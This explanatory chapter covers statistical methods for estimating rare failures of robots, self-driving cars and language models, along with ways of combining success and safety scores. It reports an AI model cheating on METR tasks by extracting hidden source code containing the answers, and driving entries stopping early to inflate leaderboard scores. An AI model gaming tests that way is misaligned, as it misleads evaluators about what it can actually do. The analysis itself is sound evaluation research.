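Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that describes the largest or smallest values in a sample. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) describes two ways to apply it to traffic. One divides the observations into fixed blocks, such as hours, and fits a curve to the worst value in each block. The other, called peaks over threshold, fits a curve to every value beyond a chosen threshold. For the delivery robot, it works as follows:

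1. Choose a threshold u, and treat every run with a smallest clearance below u as a near miss.
2. For each near miss, calculate the depth y = u − smallest clearance.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the depths. Under this distribution, the chance that a near miss is deeper than y is (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. When ξ = 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).
4. Contact happens at depth u, so the failure rate is the share of runs that are near misses multiplied by (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ).

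The theory justifies this family of curves because, for a wide range of distributions, the depths follow it more closely as the threshold becomes more extreme.

Suppose that the robot comes within 0.5 m of the person in 50 of 1,000 runs, with a mean depth of 0.10 m, and never touches anyone. The estimated collision rate then depends heavily on the shape:

| Shape ξ | Scale σ | Estimated collision rate |
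|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 0.08 m | 1 in 1,150 |
| 0 | 0.10 m | 1 in 3,000 |
| −0.2 | 0.12 m | 1 in 156,000 |

All three curves have the same mean depth. With 50 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.14, so the data can't reliably distinguish the curves. If ξ were −0.25, the curve would end exactly at contact and the estimated collision rate would be zero. An estimate from this method is therefore not very useful without its uncertainty. Raising the threshold to 0.7 m would give more near misses, but many of them would be ordinary passes, which may follow a different curve.

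The margin also has to reach a known, finite value at failure. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) fits a curve to the tail of the time to collision and counts zero or less as a crash. It negates each value so that the most dangerous ones become the largest. Taking the reciprocal would also make them the largest, but a crash would then lie at infinity, which no fitted curve can reach. *The effect of data transformation on the severe event prediction* (2025) studies how such transformations affect the predictions.

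### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

Splitting simulates a failure in stages, so it doesn't have to extend a curve beyond the data. Suppose that one run in ten brings the robot within 0.8 m of the person. The evaluator saves the state of the simulation at the moment each of these runs crosses 0.8 m, then starts new runs from the saved states. If one in ten of those comes within 0.4 m, the evaluator saves the states again and repeats the process. If one in ten of the final runs ends in contact, the failure rate is

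0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

The saving comes from estimating three common events in place of one rare event. For an event with probability p, the squared relative error after n independent runs is (1 − p)/(pn) on average. An error of 10% means a squared error of 0.01:

- Plain simulation: 0.999/(0.001n) = 0.01, so n is about 100,000.
- Splitting: each level contributes 0.9/(0.1n) = 9/n, and the three contributions add up to 27/n. Setting this to 0.01 gives n = 2,700 runs per level, or 8,100 in total.

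The advantage grows as failures become rarer. For a rate of one in a million, plain simulation needs 100 million runs, while six ideal levels need 32,400.

These figures assume that every level has the same probability and that the runs at each level are independent, but real runs often aren't independent. If nothing random happens after a run starts, every new run from a saved state ends the same way. The evaluator then has to make small changes to the starting conditions and keep only those that still bring the robot past the current level. Successive runs made this way resemble each other, so the real error is larger than the formula gives.

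### Distance measured in disturbances

A margin in metres doesn't show how unlucky a run has to be before the margin disappears. Suppose that two things vary between runs: when the person sets off (u₁) and how fast they walk (u₂). Each is measured in standard deviations from its average and has a normal distribution. The robot's smallest clearance in metres is

margin = 0.6 − 0.15u₁ − 0.2u₂

An average run has a margin of 0.6 m. Contact happens when 0.15u₁ + 0.2u₂ is at least 0.6, which is true of every point beyond a straight line on a graph of u₁ against u₂. The shortest distance from the average run to that line is

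0.6/√(0.15² + 0.2²) = 0.6/0.25 = 2.4

and the nearest point on it is (1.44, 1.92). Engineers call this distance the reliability index. The failure rate is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.4, which is 0.8%.

In this example, the index is the mean margin divided by the margin's standard deviation. The same ratio determined how often policies P and Q broke the clearance rule.

The conversion from index to failure rate is exact only when the boundary is a straight line. If every combination of disturbances more than 2.4 from the average caused a collision, the index would be the same, but the failure rate would be 5.6%, about seven times as high. The problem gets worse with more disturbances. With 100 independent disturbances, a typical run is already about 10 from the average, so the nearest failure may account for very little of the risk.

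When disturbances are normally distributed, the nearest failure is also the most likely one, because probability density falls with distance from the mean. Some test programs search for this failure directly. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) summarises one such method, adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely disturbances that cause a failure. If the disturbances at each step are independent and normally distributed, this means minimising the sum of their squares, so the program searches for the same point that is used to calculate the reliability index.

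Importance sampling can use a single likely failure to estimate the failure rate. The evaluator centres the simulated disturbances on that failure, at (1.44, 1.92), so that about half of the runs fail. Each failure is then weighted by how likely its disturbances are in normal use relative to the test. In this example, estimating the failure rate to within 10% takes about 275 runs, compared with 12,100 without importance sampling. If the robot could also fail in a different way, such as when a person walks unusually slowly, these runs would probably miss it.

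### Tests on simulated agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind ran an early test of such methods on learned policies in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). They trained one policy to drive a simulated car without hitting walls and another to keep a simulated humanoid standing. The median version of the standing policy fell only once in 110,000 runs. Random testing could easily miss such falls even with as many runs as training used, just under 300,000.

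They trained a neural network to predict which starting conditions would cause a failure. Because the finished policies failed so rarely, the network learned from failures earlier in training, when the policies were weaker. An estimator then tested the finished policy mostly on the conditions that the network considered risky, and corrected for this with importance sampling:

| Runs needed | Random testing | With the learned predictor |
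|---|---|---|
| Driving: find one failure (median) | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving: estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Standing: find one failure (median) | 110,000 | 33 |
| Standing: estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Estimating a failure rate here means getting within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of attempts. Estimating saves fewer runs than searching for a failure because a search can stop once it finds any failure, while an estimator has to sample every kind.

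The approach changes the second premise from near misses resembling failures to weaker policies failing in ways related to the final policy's failures. If the network wrongly rates some conditions as safe, the estimator rarely tests them, and the estimated failure rate will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues didn't compare their method with splitting because splitting needs a continuous score and their only signal was whether a run failed. The humanoid's lowest head height would have been a natural score, since they defined a fall as the head dropping below a set height.

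Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, did use a continuous safety score. Their method resembles splitting but replaces the hard levels with a gradually increasing preference for dangerous runs. It also uses the slope of the score to work out which changes in conditions bring a run closer to failure. They compared it with plain simulation and ordinary splitting, using the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator calls. The typical errors below are the square roots of the mean squared relative errors they report over ten trials:

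| System | Failure rate | Plain | Splitting | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing in gusts | 1 in 43,000 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Car climbing a hill | 1 in 62,000 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Racing policy 1 | 1 in 40,000 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing policy 2 | 1 in 105,000 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting was far more accurate than plain simulation for the rocket but less accurate for the car on the hill. For a failure as rare as the car's, the ideal formula gives an error of about 6% with 50,000 independent runs, but the actual error was 74%, so an evaluator who relied on the formula would have been far too confident. The failures occupied an irregular region of starting positions and speeds, so small changes to a nearly failed run often didn't lead to other failures.

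The hill example also shows that a proof may cover only a narrow set of conditions. Other researchers had formally verified that the controller would succeed from every starting position in a given range if the car started at rest. When Sinha and colleagues added a small random starting speed, the controller sometimes failed.

The two racing policies had almost the same average reward (903 and 899, with standard deviations close to 50), but policy 1 had a disastrous run about 2.6 times as often as policy 2.

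All these results describe failures in a simulator, and newer learned simulators may be least reliable near the boundary between success and failure. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models, which are neural networks that predict what a robot will see after each action. It used pairs of similar scenes where a policy's success rate changed sharply from one to the other, for example because someone had moved a basket. In one set of simulated tasks, 95.2% of the world models' responses understated the change. An evaluator who ran splitting inside such a model could therefore get a precise but inaccurate estimate of the policy's failure rate.

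### Do near misses on the road predict crashes?

Traffic researchers, who call a near miss between road users a "conflict", can compare their estimates with real crashes. A simple way to estimate the number of crashes is to multiply the number of conflicts by a fixed ratio of crashes to conflicts. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains that extreme value theory does not need this ratio because it estimates the chance of a crash from how close the conflicts came to being crashes. The paper cites a 2006 study by Songchitruksa and Tarko that applied this idea to right-angle collisions at urban intersections, with post-encroachment time as the margin.

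*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* cites work in which extreme value methods predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression models. This supports the approach, but crash records are often too sparse to test it strictly. If a junction had four crashes during a study, the 95% confidence interval for its true average would run from 1.1 to 10.2, so two predictions that differ by a factor of nine could both fit the record.

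*From Lagging to Leading* (2026), a study of hard braking as an indicator of crash risk, describes two tests that Guo and colleagues proposed for near misses. Near misses and crashes should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. Differences in traffic alone can easily produce this correlation. A road with ten times as much traffic will probably have more hard braking and more crashes, even if the two have unrelated causes. Comparing rates per vehicle removes the most obvious part of this problem.

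Checking estimates for automated vehicles is harder still. *From Lagging to Leading* cites a study that found it would take decades of data to confirm their safety from crashes alone. Researchers have therefore applied extreme value theory to records of events other than crashes. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) uses near-collisions in field data from Volvo cars. Its margin is the brake threat number, usually defined as the braking needed to avoid a collision divided by the braking available. A value above 1 means that braking alone can't prevent the collision. The robot facing the wall in the earlier example would score 2.5/2 = 1.25.

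*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applies extreme value models to sensor data from Waymo's self-driving cars. A thesis on self-driving data, *Real-time safety and mobility assessment using extreme value theory modeling* (2025), reports that models with two danger indicators gave more accurate and reliable estimates of crash risk than models with one. A second indicator can detect dangers that the first does not, such as close following when the first is time to collision.

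A self-driving car's sensors record conflicts between other road users as well as those involving the car. A model based on conflicts between other road users estimates how dangerous the road is, not how safe the car's driving policy is. An evaluator testing the policy should include only conflicts that involve the car, and should start a new dataset after each major software update.

### Failures that give no warning

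The first premise fails when a margin covers only some kinds of harm. For example, clearance from the person doesn't measure how close the robot is to tipping over on a kerb. Anis (2025) notes in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* that most near-miss models leave out kerbs, lane edges and barriers, so they record no near miss when a car leaves the road without approaching another vehicle.

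The second premise is weakest for sudden faults. In simulated tests of an arm with a two-finger gripper, Kim recorded 10,283 failures in 20,000 attempts to pick up and place an object. Lost grips caused 26.6% of the failures and collisions 20.4%, and the rest were timeouts and missed grasps. A clearance margin would give no information about the lost grips, since an arm can drop an object far from everything else. A better margin for that failure is the grip force minus the force needed to hold the object, but calculating it requires force measurements, which a video recording doesn't contain.

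Margins may not help predict collisions caused by sensor outages, like the camera failures in the earlier certification example. If near misses correctly predict one collision in 100,000 runs from ordinary misjudgements, but the cameras also cut out in one run in 10,000 and a tenth of those runs end in a collision, the true collision rate is twice the estimate. Splitting can miss these collisions too, because although a robot with failed cameras passes through 0.8 m and 0.4 m before it collides, a simulation with 2,700 runs per level will probably never include an outage. An evaluator should estimate such faults separately, for example by deliberately switching off the cameras and multiplying the resulting collision rate by the known rate of outages.

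Software settings can also cause failures that earlier near misses didn't predict. In *Same Weights, Different Robot*, Tai (2026) replayed successful demonstrations on a simulated robot arm, changing only the settings that convert a model's output into physical movements. All 28 replays succeeded with the correct settings, but only 2 did with settings from a similar dataset. The replays couldn't correct their course, so a closed-loop policy might have done better. Even so, margins recorded under the correct settings wouldn't have predicted the effect of the change.

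The third premise can fail because the policy itself behaves differently at close range. Take the example with 50 near misses and ξ = 0, where the estimated collision rate was one in 3,000. Suppose that the robot's sensors can't detect anyone closer than 0.3 m, so that every run that gets this close ends in contact. The true rate would then be the chance of coming within 0.3 m, which is

0.05 × e^(−0.2/0.1) = 0.7%

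or 20 times the estimate. An emergency brake that engages at 0.3 m would have the opposite effect, and the estimate would be too high. In both cases, the evaluator needs data from inside 0.3 m, which may require staged tests with a dummy.

Training a policy to improve its margins can weaken all three premises. A developer who penalises hard braking, for example, may get a car that brakes too gently when it needs to stop. Near misses, as measured by hard braking, would then fall while crashes increased.

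Training can make a policy safer but make its near misses a worse guide to its collision rate. Suppose a policy has 1,000 near misses and 10 collisions per million runs. Nine of the collisions develop from near misses and one comes from a sudden fault. Training then removes 90% of the near misses and 90% of the collisions that develop from them. The old ratio of one collision per 100 near misses now predicts one collision per million runs, but the true figure is 1.9. The ratio underestimates the rate because training did not reduce collisions from sudden faults, which now make up a larger share of the total.

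### Rare outputs of language models

Developers of language models have a similar problem. A model might refuse every harmful request in a test of 1,000 queries and still answer some after release, when it receives billions. Each test output is either harmful or not, so if none are harmful, counting them gives no estimate of how often the model will fail.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, replace the yes/no result with a continuous number, the probability that a given query produces a harmful output. They call this the elicitation probability, and it plays the same part as a margin. They then apply extreme value theory:

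1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed each score.
4. Extend the line to the much larger number of queries expected after release.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of 0.1% and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1%. The value of −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 100,000 will produce a harmful output about 13% of the time.

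Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information sent to versions of Claude from 2024. To save computing time, most of their tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of all possible harmful answers. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from up to 500,000. The baseline fits a single bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest ones:

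| Forecast | Average error, extreme value method | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so 1.7 means a factor of about 50. For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Many of these probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. Underestimates create false confidence, and the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

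A smaller test, closer to real use, estimated each elicitation probability from repeated outputs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting any answer that contained a key piece of harmful information. The average error was 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query would have an elicitation probability above one half.

These tests covered increases of up to a thousandfold, so a millionfold forecast, from 1,000 queries to a billion, would extend the line far beyond the tested range. Jones and colleagues also assume that queries after release resemble the test queries, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model.

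In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate each elicitation probability, drawing outputs from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs.

They also found that testing each query once can miss most of the risk. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when they took only its most likely output. When they sampled 10,000 outputs per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the queries.

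Angell and colleagues had another model reword each query 25 times without trying to trick the target model, and some of these rewrites changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. They used 30% of the rewrites to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. However, the split was random, so rewrites of the same query probably appeared in both groups, which would make this an easier test than forecasting the risk of entirely new questions.

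## Scoring success, speed and safety together

A developer who has to choose one policy usually wants a single ranking. To get one, an evaluator has to combine the separate scores, starting with success and safety. If "safe" means keeping the 0.5 m rule, the five delivery runs fall into four groups:

| | Kept the rule | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the dock | A and B (safe success) | C (unsafe success) |
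| Did not reach the dock | D | E |

The success rate is 3/5, the safe success rate is 2/5 and the unsafe success rate is 1/5. An evaluator has to count safe successes run by run, because the success rate and the violation rate don't determine them. Three of the five runs reached the dock and two broke the rule, but the safe success rate would be 1/5 if both violations had happened in successful runs and 3/5 if both had happened in unsuccessful runs.

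The safe success rate does not show how the other runs failed. If the robot had frozen in E instead of hitting the person, the rate would still be 2/5, so an evaluator should report all four groups.

### Unsafe success on 97 tasks

Luo and colleagues use the safe success rate as the main score in *SAFESTAGE*, the benchmark that includes the orange on the plate. Each of the benchmark's 97 tasks has one safety condition, at least one direct but unsafe way to reach the goal, and at least one safe way. In one task, a robot arm must move a coffee can that has a bottle resting on it. If the arm moves the can first, it completes the task but drops the bottle.

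They tested four general-purpose robot policies, none of them tuned for these tasks. Each policy attempted each task 30 times under each of three prompts, which makes 34,920 rollouts. The plain prompt gave only the task, the general prompt added a request to work safely, and the specific prompt described the hazard:

| Tasks and prompt | Success | Safe success | Unsafe success | Any violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
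| Hazard present at the start (27 tasks), plain | 30.5% | 3.8% | 26.7% | 91.8% |
| Hazard during the movement (40 tasks), plain | 34.8% | 17.1% | 17.7% | 67.9% |
| Hazard left at the end (30 tasks), plain | 35.2% | 5.6% | 29.7% | 52.1% |
| All tasks, plain | 33.7% | 9.8% | 23.9% | 69.7% |
| All tasks, general | 33.7% | 10.1% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| All tasks, specific | 22.0% | 5.9% | 16.1% | 71.6% |

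With the plain prompt, 71% of successful rollouts were unsafe. Luo and colleagues designed every task to have an unsafe shortcut, so the rate in an ordinary kitchen may be different.

Unsuccessful rollouts broke the safety condition about as often, at 69%, because opposite differences for two types of hazard offset each other. When the hazard arose during the movement, 51% of successful rollouts were unsafe, compared with 77% of unsuccessful ones. When the hazard was in the final state, the figures were 84% and 35%, probably because a robot that never places an object rarely leaves it in a dangerous position.

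With the specific prompt, the robots completed fewer tasks, and the unsafe share of their successes rose slightly, to 73%. Unsafe success fell from 23.9% to 16.1%, but safe success also fell, from 9.8% to 5.9%.

### When a success breaks the rules

An evaluator who wants a single success rate for the delivery robot can count C as a success (3/5), count it as a failure (2/5) or leave it out (2/4).

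The same choice can matter far more when the final score is an extrapolation. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In some runs the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

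| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the middle interval is so wide. Fixing this requires closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks. These figures date from June 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's newer evaluations, from that November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

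The choice is easier in a safety evaluation. C came too close to the person whether or not the robot could have reached the dock properly, so it shouldn't get full credit or be left out.

### A weighted sum

A weighted sum gives points for success and speed and subtracts points for violations. For example, let S be 1 for a run that reaches the dock at time t, and V be 1 for a run that breaks the 0.5 m rule:

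score = S × [1 + 0.3 × (1 − t/30)] − w × V

This gives 1.16 for A, 1.19 for B, 1.20 − w for C, 0 for D and −w for E. The weight w decides the order:

| Weight w | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and 0.01 | C, B, A, D, E |
| Between 0.01 and 0.04 | B, C, A, D, E |
| Between 0.04 and 1.2 | B, A, C, D, E |
| Above 1.2 | B, A, D, C, E |

The unsafe success in C therefore scores higher than the motionless robot in D only if w is below 1.2. The recordings cannot determine what w should be, because w sets how many deliveries make up for one violation. With w = 12, for example, it takes ten deliveries as fast as C's.

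This formula also subtracts the same amount for a close pass as for a collision and does not reward clearance beyond 0.5 m, so B scores higher than A at every weight.

The policy's mean score is 0.71 − 0.4w, so it scores higher than a robot that never moves if w is below about 1.8. If evaluators report such ranges, readers with different priorities can check whether the ranking holds for them.

### Limits that a policy must meet together

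Instead of trading one score against another, an evaluator can set a limit for each and reject any policy that misses one. In *ROBOGATE*, a test for industrial robot arms, Kim approves a policy only if it meets all five of these conditions:

- it grasps the object successfully in at least 92% of runs
- its mean episode time is at most 1.1 times that of a baseline controller
- it has no collisions
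- it drops the object in at most 3% of runs
- its rate of missed grasps is at most 1.2 times the baseline's

Kim also calculates a weighted score out of 100, with 30 points for success, 25 for having no collisions, 20 for episode time, 15 for performance on difficult cases and 10 for comparison with the baseline. The two methods rate the same policy very differently. A version of GR00T N1.6 tuned on another simulator's tasks scored 49 despite missing the object in all 68 test scenarios, while a scripted controller that succeeded in all 68 scored only 76.

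The tuned model got the full 25 points for avoiding collisions, plus credit for its short episodes, which averaged 2.2 s because it failed quickly. Kim interprets the score as a sign that models learn to avoid collisions before they learn to complete tasks. That may be true, but an arm that closes its gripper on air after two seconds has little chance to hit anything, like the arms in *ManiGuard* that rarely engaged with their tasks. Under the five limits, the model fails immediately.

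Limits set relative to a baseline can be stricter than they look. If the baseline is the scripted controller, which never missed a grasp, a limit of 1.2 times its rate of missed grasps is zero. A single miss would then disqualify a policy that succeeded in 67 of 68 runs, even though the first condition allows up to 8% of runs to fail.

### Penalties that multiply

Driving benchmarks often multiply a score for progress by a penalty for unsafe behavior. CARLA, a driving simulator with a public leaderboard, uses

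driving score = R × P

where R is the percentage of the route completed and P is a penalty factor that starts at 1. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplies P by a fixed number. The current rules, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, instead add up a coefficient c for each infraction:

P = 1 / (1 + sum of the coefficients)

| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient c in 2.1 | P after one infraction in 2.1 |
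|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The two versions give almost the same score after a single infraction but different scores when infractions accumulate. After ten collisions with pedestrians, a car keeps 0.1% of its score under the old formula and 9% under the new one.

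### How stopping early raised the driving score

The old formula rewarded cars for giving up. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, explain why. Suppose that infractions multiply P by a factor I per kilometre on average, and that a car stops after completing a fraction x of a route L km long. Its score is then about

100 × x × I^(xL)

Credit for distance grows steadily, but the penalty compounds. If I is low enough, the score peaks before the end of the route, at

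x = −1 / (L × ln I)

For their own driving system, Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I at 0.43 and L at 10.3 km, which puts the peak at 11.5% of the route, or 1.18 km. They tested this on 20 long routes:

| | Route completed | Penalty factor P | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Stops early | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |

Stopping early multiplied the score by five without improving the driving. CARLA penalises driving too slowly, but it applies that penalty only when the car completes each quarter of the route, so a car that stops after 11.5% avoids it.

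Zimmerlin and colleagues programmed their own leaderboard entry to stop after 1.5 km. Because none of the other leading entries completed more than 18.1% of the route, they infer that those entries also stopped early, deliberately or not. The low completion rates are weaker evidence than their experiment, since a car that gets stuck also completes little of the route.

One proposal is to replace P with I, the penalty per kilometre. The score becomes 100 × x × I, which rises in proportion to the distance driven. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports this normalised score for long routes and the official score for other benchmarks.

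CARLA chose a different solution, the sum of coefficients in version 2.1. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), the new formula strongly encourages cars to finish the route. If infractions happen at a steady rate and their coefficients add up to k per kilometre, the score is

100x / (1 + kLx)

This increases with x all the way to the end, so a car with a steady infraction rate no longer gains by stopping.

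Stopping can still score higher when the danger is uneven along the route. Suppose a car has completed 80% of a route without an infraction and reaches a junction where it has a probability q of hitting a pedestrian. Parking there scores 80, while continuing scores 100 − 50q on average if nothing else goes wrong, so parking scores higher when q is above 40%. A careful driver would also stop at such odds, although a car stopped in its lane creates other dangers.

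A more serious problem is that a collision lowers the score too little. A car that hits one pedestrian and finishes the route scores 50, while a car that drives perfectly for 40% of the route and then stops scores 40. By the same formula, if the delivery robot in E covered 60% of its route before it hit the person, it would score 60 × 0.5 = 30, while the motionless robot in D would score zero.

### Penalties that cancel the whole score

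nuPlan and NAVSIM, two driving benchmarks built from recordings of real traffic, make the worst violations more expensive. Both multiply a weighted average by several factors, and most of those factors are zero when the car breaks the rule:

| | nuPlan | NAVSIM (2025 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | No at-fault collision, stays on the drivable area, drives in the right direction, makes enough progress | No at-fault collision, stays on the drivable area, drives in the right direction, obeys traffic lights |
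| Weights in the average | Progress 5, time to collision 5, speed limit 4, comfort 2 | Progress 5, time to collision 5, lane keeping 2, comfort 4 (two tests) |

In both benchmarks, a car that causes a collision with a pedestrian or another vehicle scores zero, however far it drives. Hitting a fixed object only halves the score.

nuPlan and NAVSIM score a motionless car differently. In nuPlan, a car that stands still when it should move scores zero because it fails the progress test. NAVSIM has no test that sets the score to zero for lack of progress, so a car that starts at rest in its lane and stays there loses the 5 of 16 points given for progress but can keep the other 11, for a score of 0.69.

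Cancelling the whole score also discards information, because a developer can't tell from a zero whether a change made the collisions less severe.

### Strict priority orders

A priority order avoids choosing weights. The evaluator lists the rules by importance, compares two runs on the most important one, and moves to the next only if the runs tie. For the delivery robot, the list might be:

1. Don't touch anyone.
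2. Keep at least 0.5 m away.
3. Reach the dock within 30 s.
4. Arrive as early as possible.

This gives the order B, A, D, C, E, the same as a weighted sum with w above 1.2. If reaching the dock ranked above the 0.5 m rule, C would move ahead of D. The evaluator no longer has to decide how many deliveries a violation is worth, but still has to decide which matters more.

Rulebooks, which Censi and colleagues proposed for self-driving cars in 2019, let an evaluator leave some of those decisions open. Each rule assigns a run a violation score, which is zero if the run complies. Run x is at least as good as run y if, for every rule that x breaks more severely than y does, y breaks a more important rule more severely than x does.

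Suppose that avoiding contact comes first, but the evaluator hasn't ranked the 0.5 m rule against reaching the dock. C breaks the 0.5 m rule more severely than D but breaks the dock rule less severely. Neither run touched anyone, so the contact rule doesn't separate them, and the rulebook leaves C and D unranked. It still ranks A and B above both, and E below both.

Priority orders work only if runs can tie on the higher-priority rules. If the second rule rewarded every extra centimetre of clearance, runs would rarely tie, and the motionless robot in D would rank first.

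The same problem arises when an evaluator compares policies by their collision rates. A policy with 1.0 collisions per million runs would rank above one with 1.1, even if the first delivered half as many parcels, and a policy that kept the robot in its charging bay might rank above both. The evaluator can treat all collision rates below some limit as equal, but then has to justify the limit.

### Keeping the scores separate

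An evaluator can also report each score and leave the trade-off to the reader. This often narrows the choice without any weights. These are the results for the four policies in *SAFESTAGE* with the general safety prompt. The last column averages the violation rates for the three groups of tasks, weighted by the number of tasks in each:

| Policy | Success | Safe success | Any violation |
|---|---|---|---|
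| Cosmos3 | 53.4% | 15.3% | 70.2% |
| π0.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 74.8% |
| DreamZero | 28.9% | 10.0% | 64.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 10.3% | 2.8% | 66.2% |

Cosmos3 succeeded more often than π0.5 and broke fewer safety conditions, so an evaluator who cares only about these two measures can discard π0.5. DreamZero also beat GR00T on both measures, although their violation rates differed by only two points.

The remaining choice is between Cosmos3 and DreamZero. In 100 rollouts, Cosmos3 would have about 24 more successes than DreamZero and six more rollouts with a violation. Cosmos3 is the better choice only if a violation matters less than about four successes. It scores higher on safe success, but that score doesn't count violations in rollouts that failed.

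Separate scores can also reveal compromises that a weighted sum would never select. Suppose three policies have these results:

| Policy | Success | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 95% | 10% |
| Middle | 80% | 6% |
| Cautious | 70% | 0% |

If the score is success minus w times violations, the middle policy beats the bold one only when w is above 3.75 and the cautious one only when w is below 1.67. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the score always ranks either the bold or the cautious policy first. But if a building manager accepts violations in up to 7% of runs, the middle policy is the best of the three.

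Many policies have an adjustable setting for caution, such as a speed limit or an allowance for model error, so one result describes only one setting. For example, as its safety filter became stricter, the maze robot of Trakas and colleagues broke its approach rule less often but took longer. An evaluator should run such a policy at several settings and plot the results as a curve. The evaluator can then compare two policies at the same violation rate, so neither looks better only because its developer chose a bolder setting.

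An evaluator who keeps more scores separate can rule out fewer policies or runs. Comparing the five delivery runs on success, arrival time, time in violation and smallest clearance eliminates only E, because D is at least as good on every score. A, B, C and D remain candidates because each beats every other run on at least one score.

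## Choosing measures for an application

Five questions narrow the choice of measures for a given system:

1. How often will it fail during testing? A hundred failures give the failure rate to within about 10%, but the three collisions in the aircraft example from *Policy Validation* leave a relative error of 58%. If tests will produce only a few failures, the evaluator needs a margin, a more frequent event or a way to concentrate on dangerous runs.
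2. Can anyone undo the harm? If not, the evaluator should count the runs in which it happens. Time in violation suits harm that stops when the violation stops.
3. Does the harm grow with depth, duration or both? A collision is worse at higher speed, however brief. Low blood sugar is worse the lower it falls and the longer it lasts.
4. Can anyone measure the boundary? Cameras can measure a robot's clearance in metres, but there is no agreed unit for how close an email came to leaking a secret.
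5. Is delay itself dangerous? If it is, the share of runs that finish by the deadline is a safety measure. If delay only costs money, time to goal can stand beside the safety measures.

### One application, several decisions

The choice of measures also depends on what the evaluator has to decide. To decide whether to release a policy, the evaluator needs a limit fixed before the test. To compare two policies, the evaluator only needs to run both under the same conditions. A developer debugging a policy needs to find the step at which runs go wrong, and an operator monitoring a deployed system needs numbers the system can produce every day.

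For the delivery robot, a release test could set limits on the contact rate and on a low quantile of the braking margin. Developers could then use time to the dock to choose among the policies that pass. The place and time of each violation would help with debugging, and the weekly share of runs below 0.5 m would suit monitoring. If the robot carried blood to an operating theatre, the release test would also need a limit on late arrivals.

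*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that operators record how far each result is from its release limit, as well as whether it passes. In one example, a system may act unsafely in at most 1% of runs. It did so in 4 of 1,500 runs before release, which puts the true rate below 0.61% with 95% confidence. A later check found 10 unsafe runs in 2,000, which raises that bound to 0.85%. The system still passes, but by a smaller margin. The increase could be due to chance, since a constant rate would produce an increase at least this large about one time in five.

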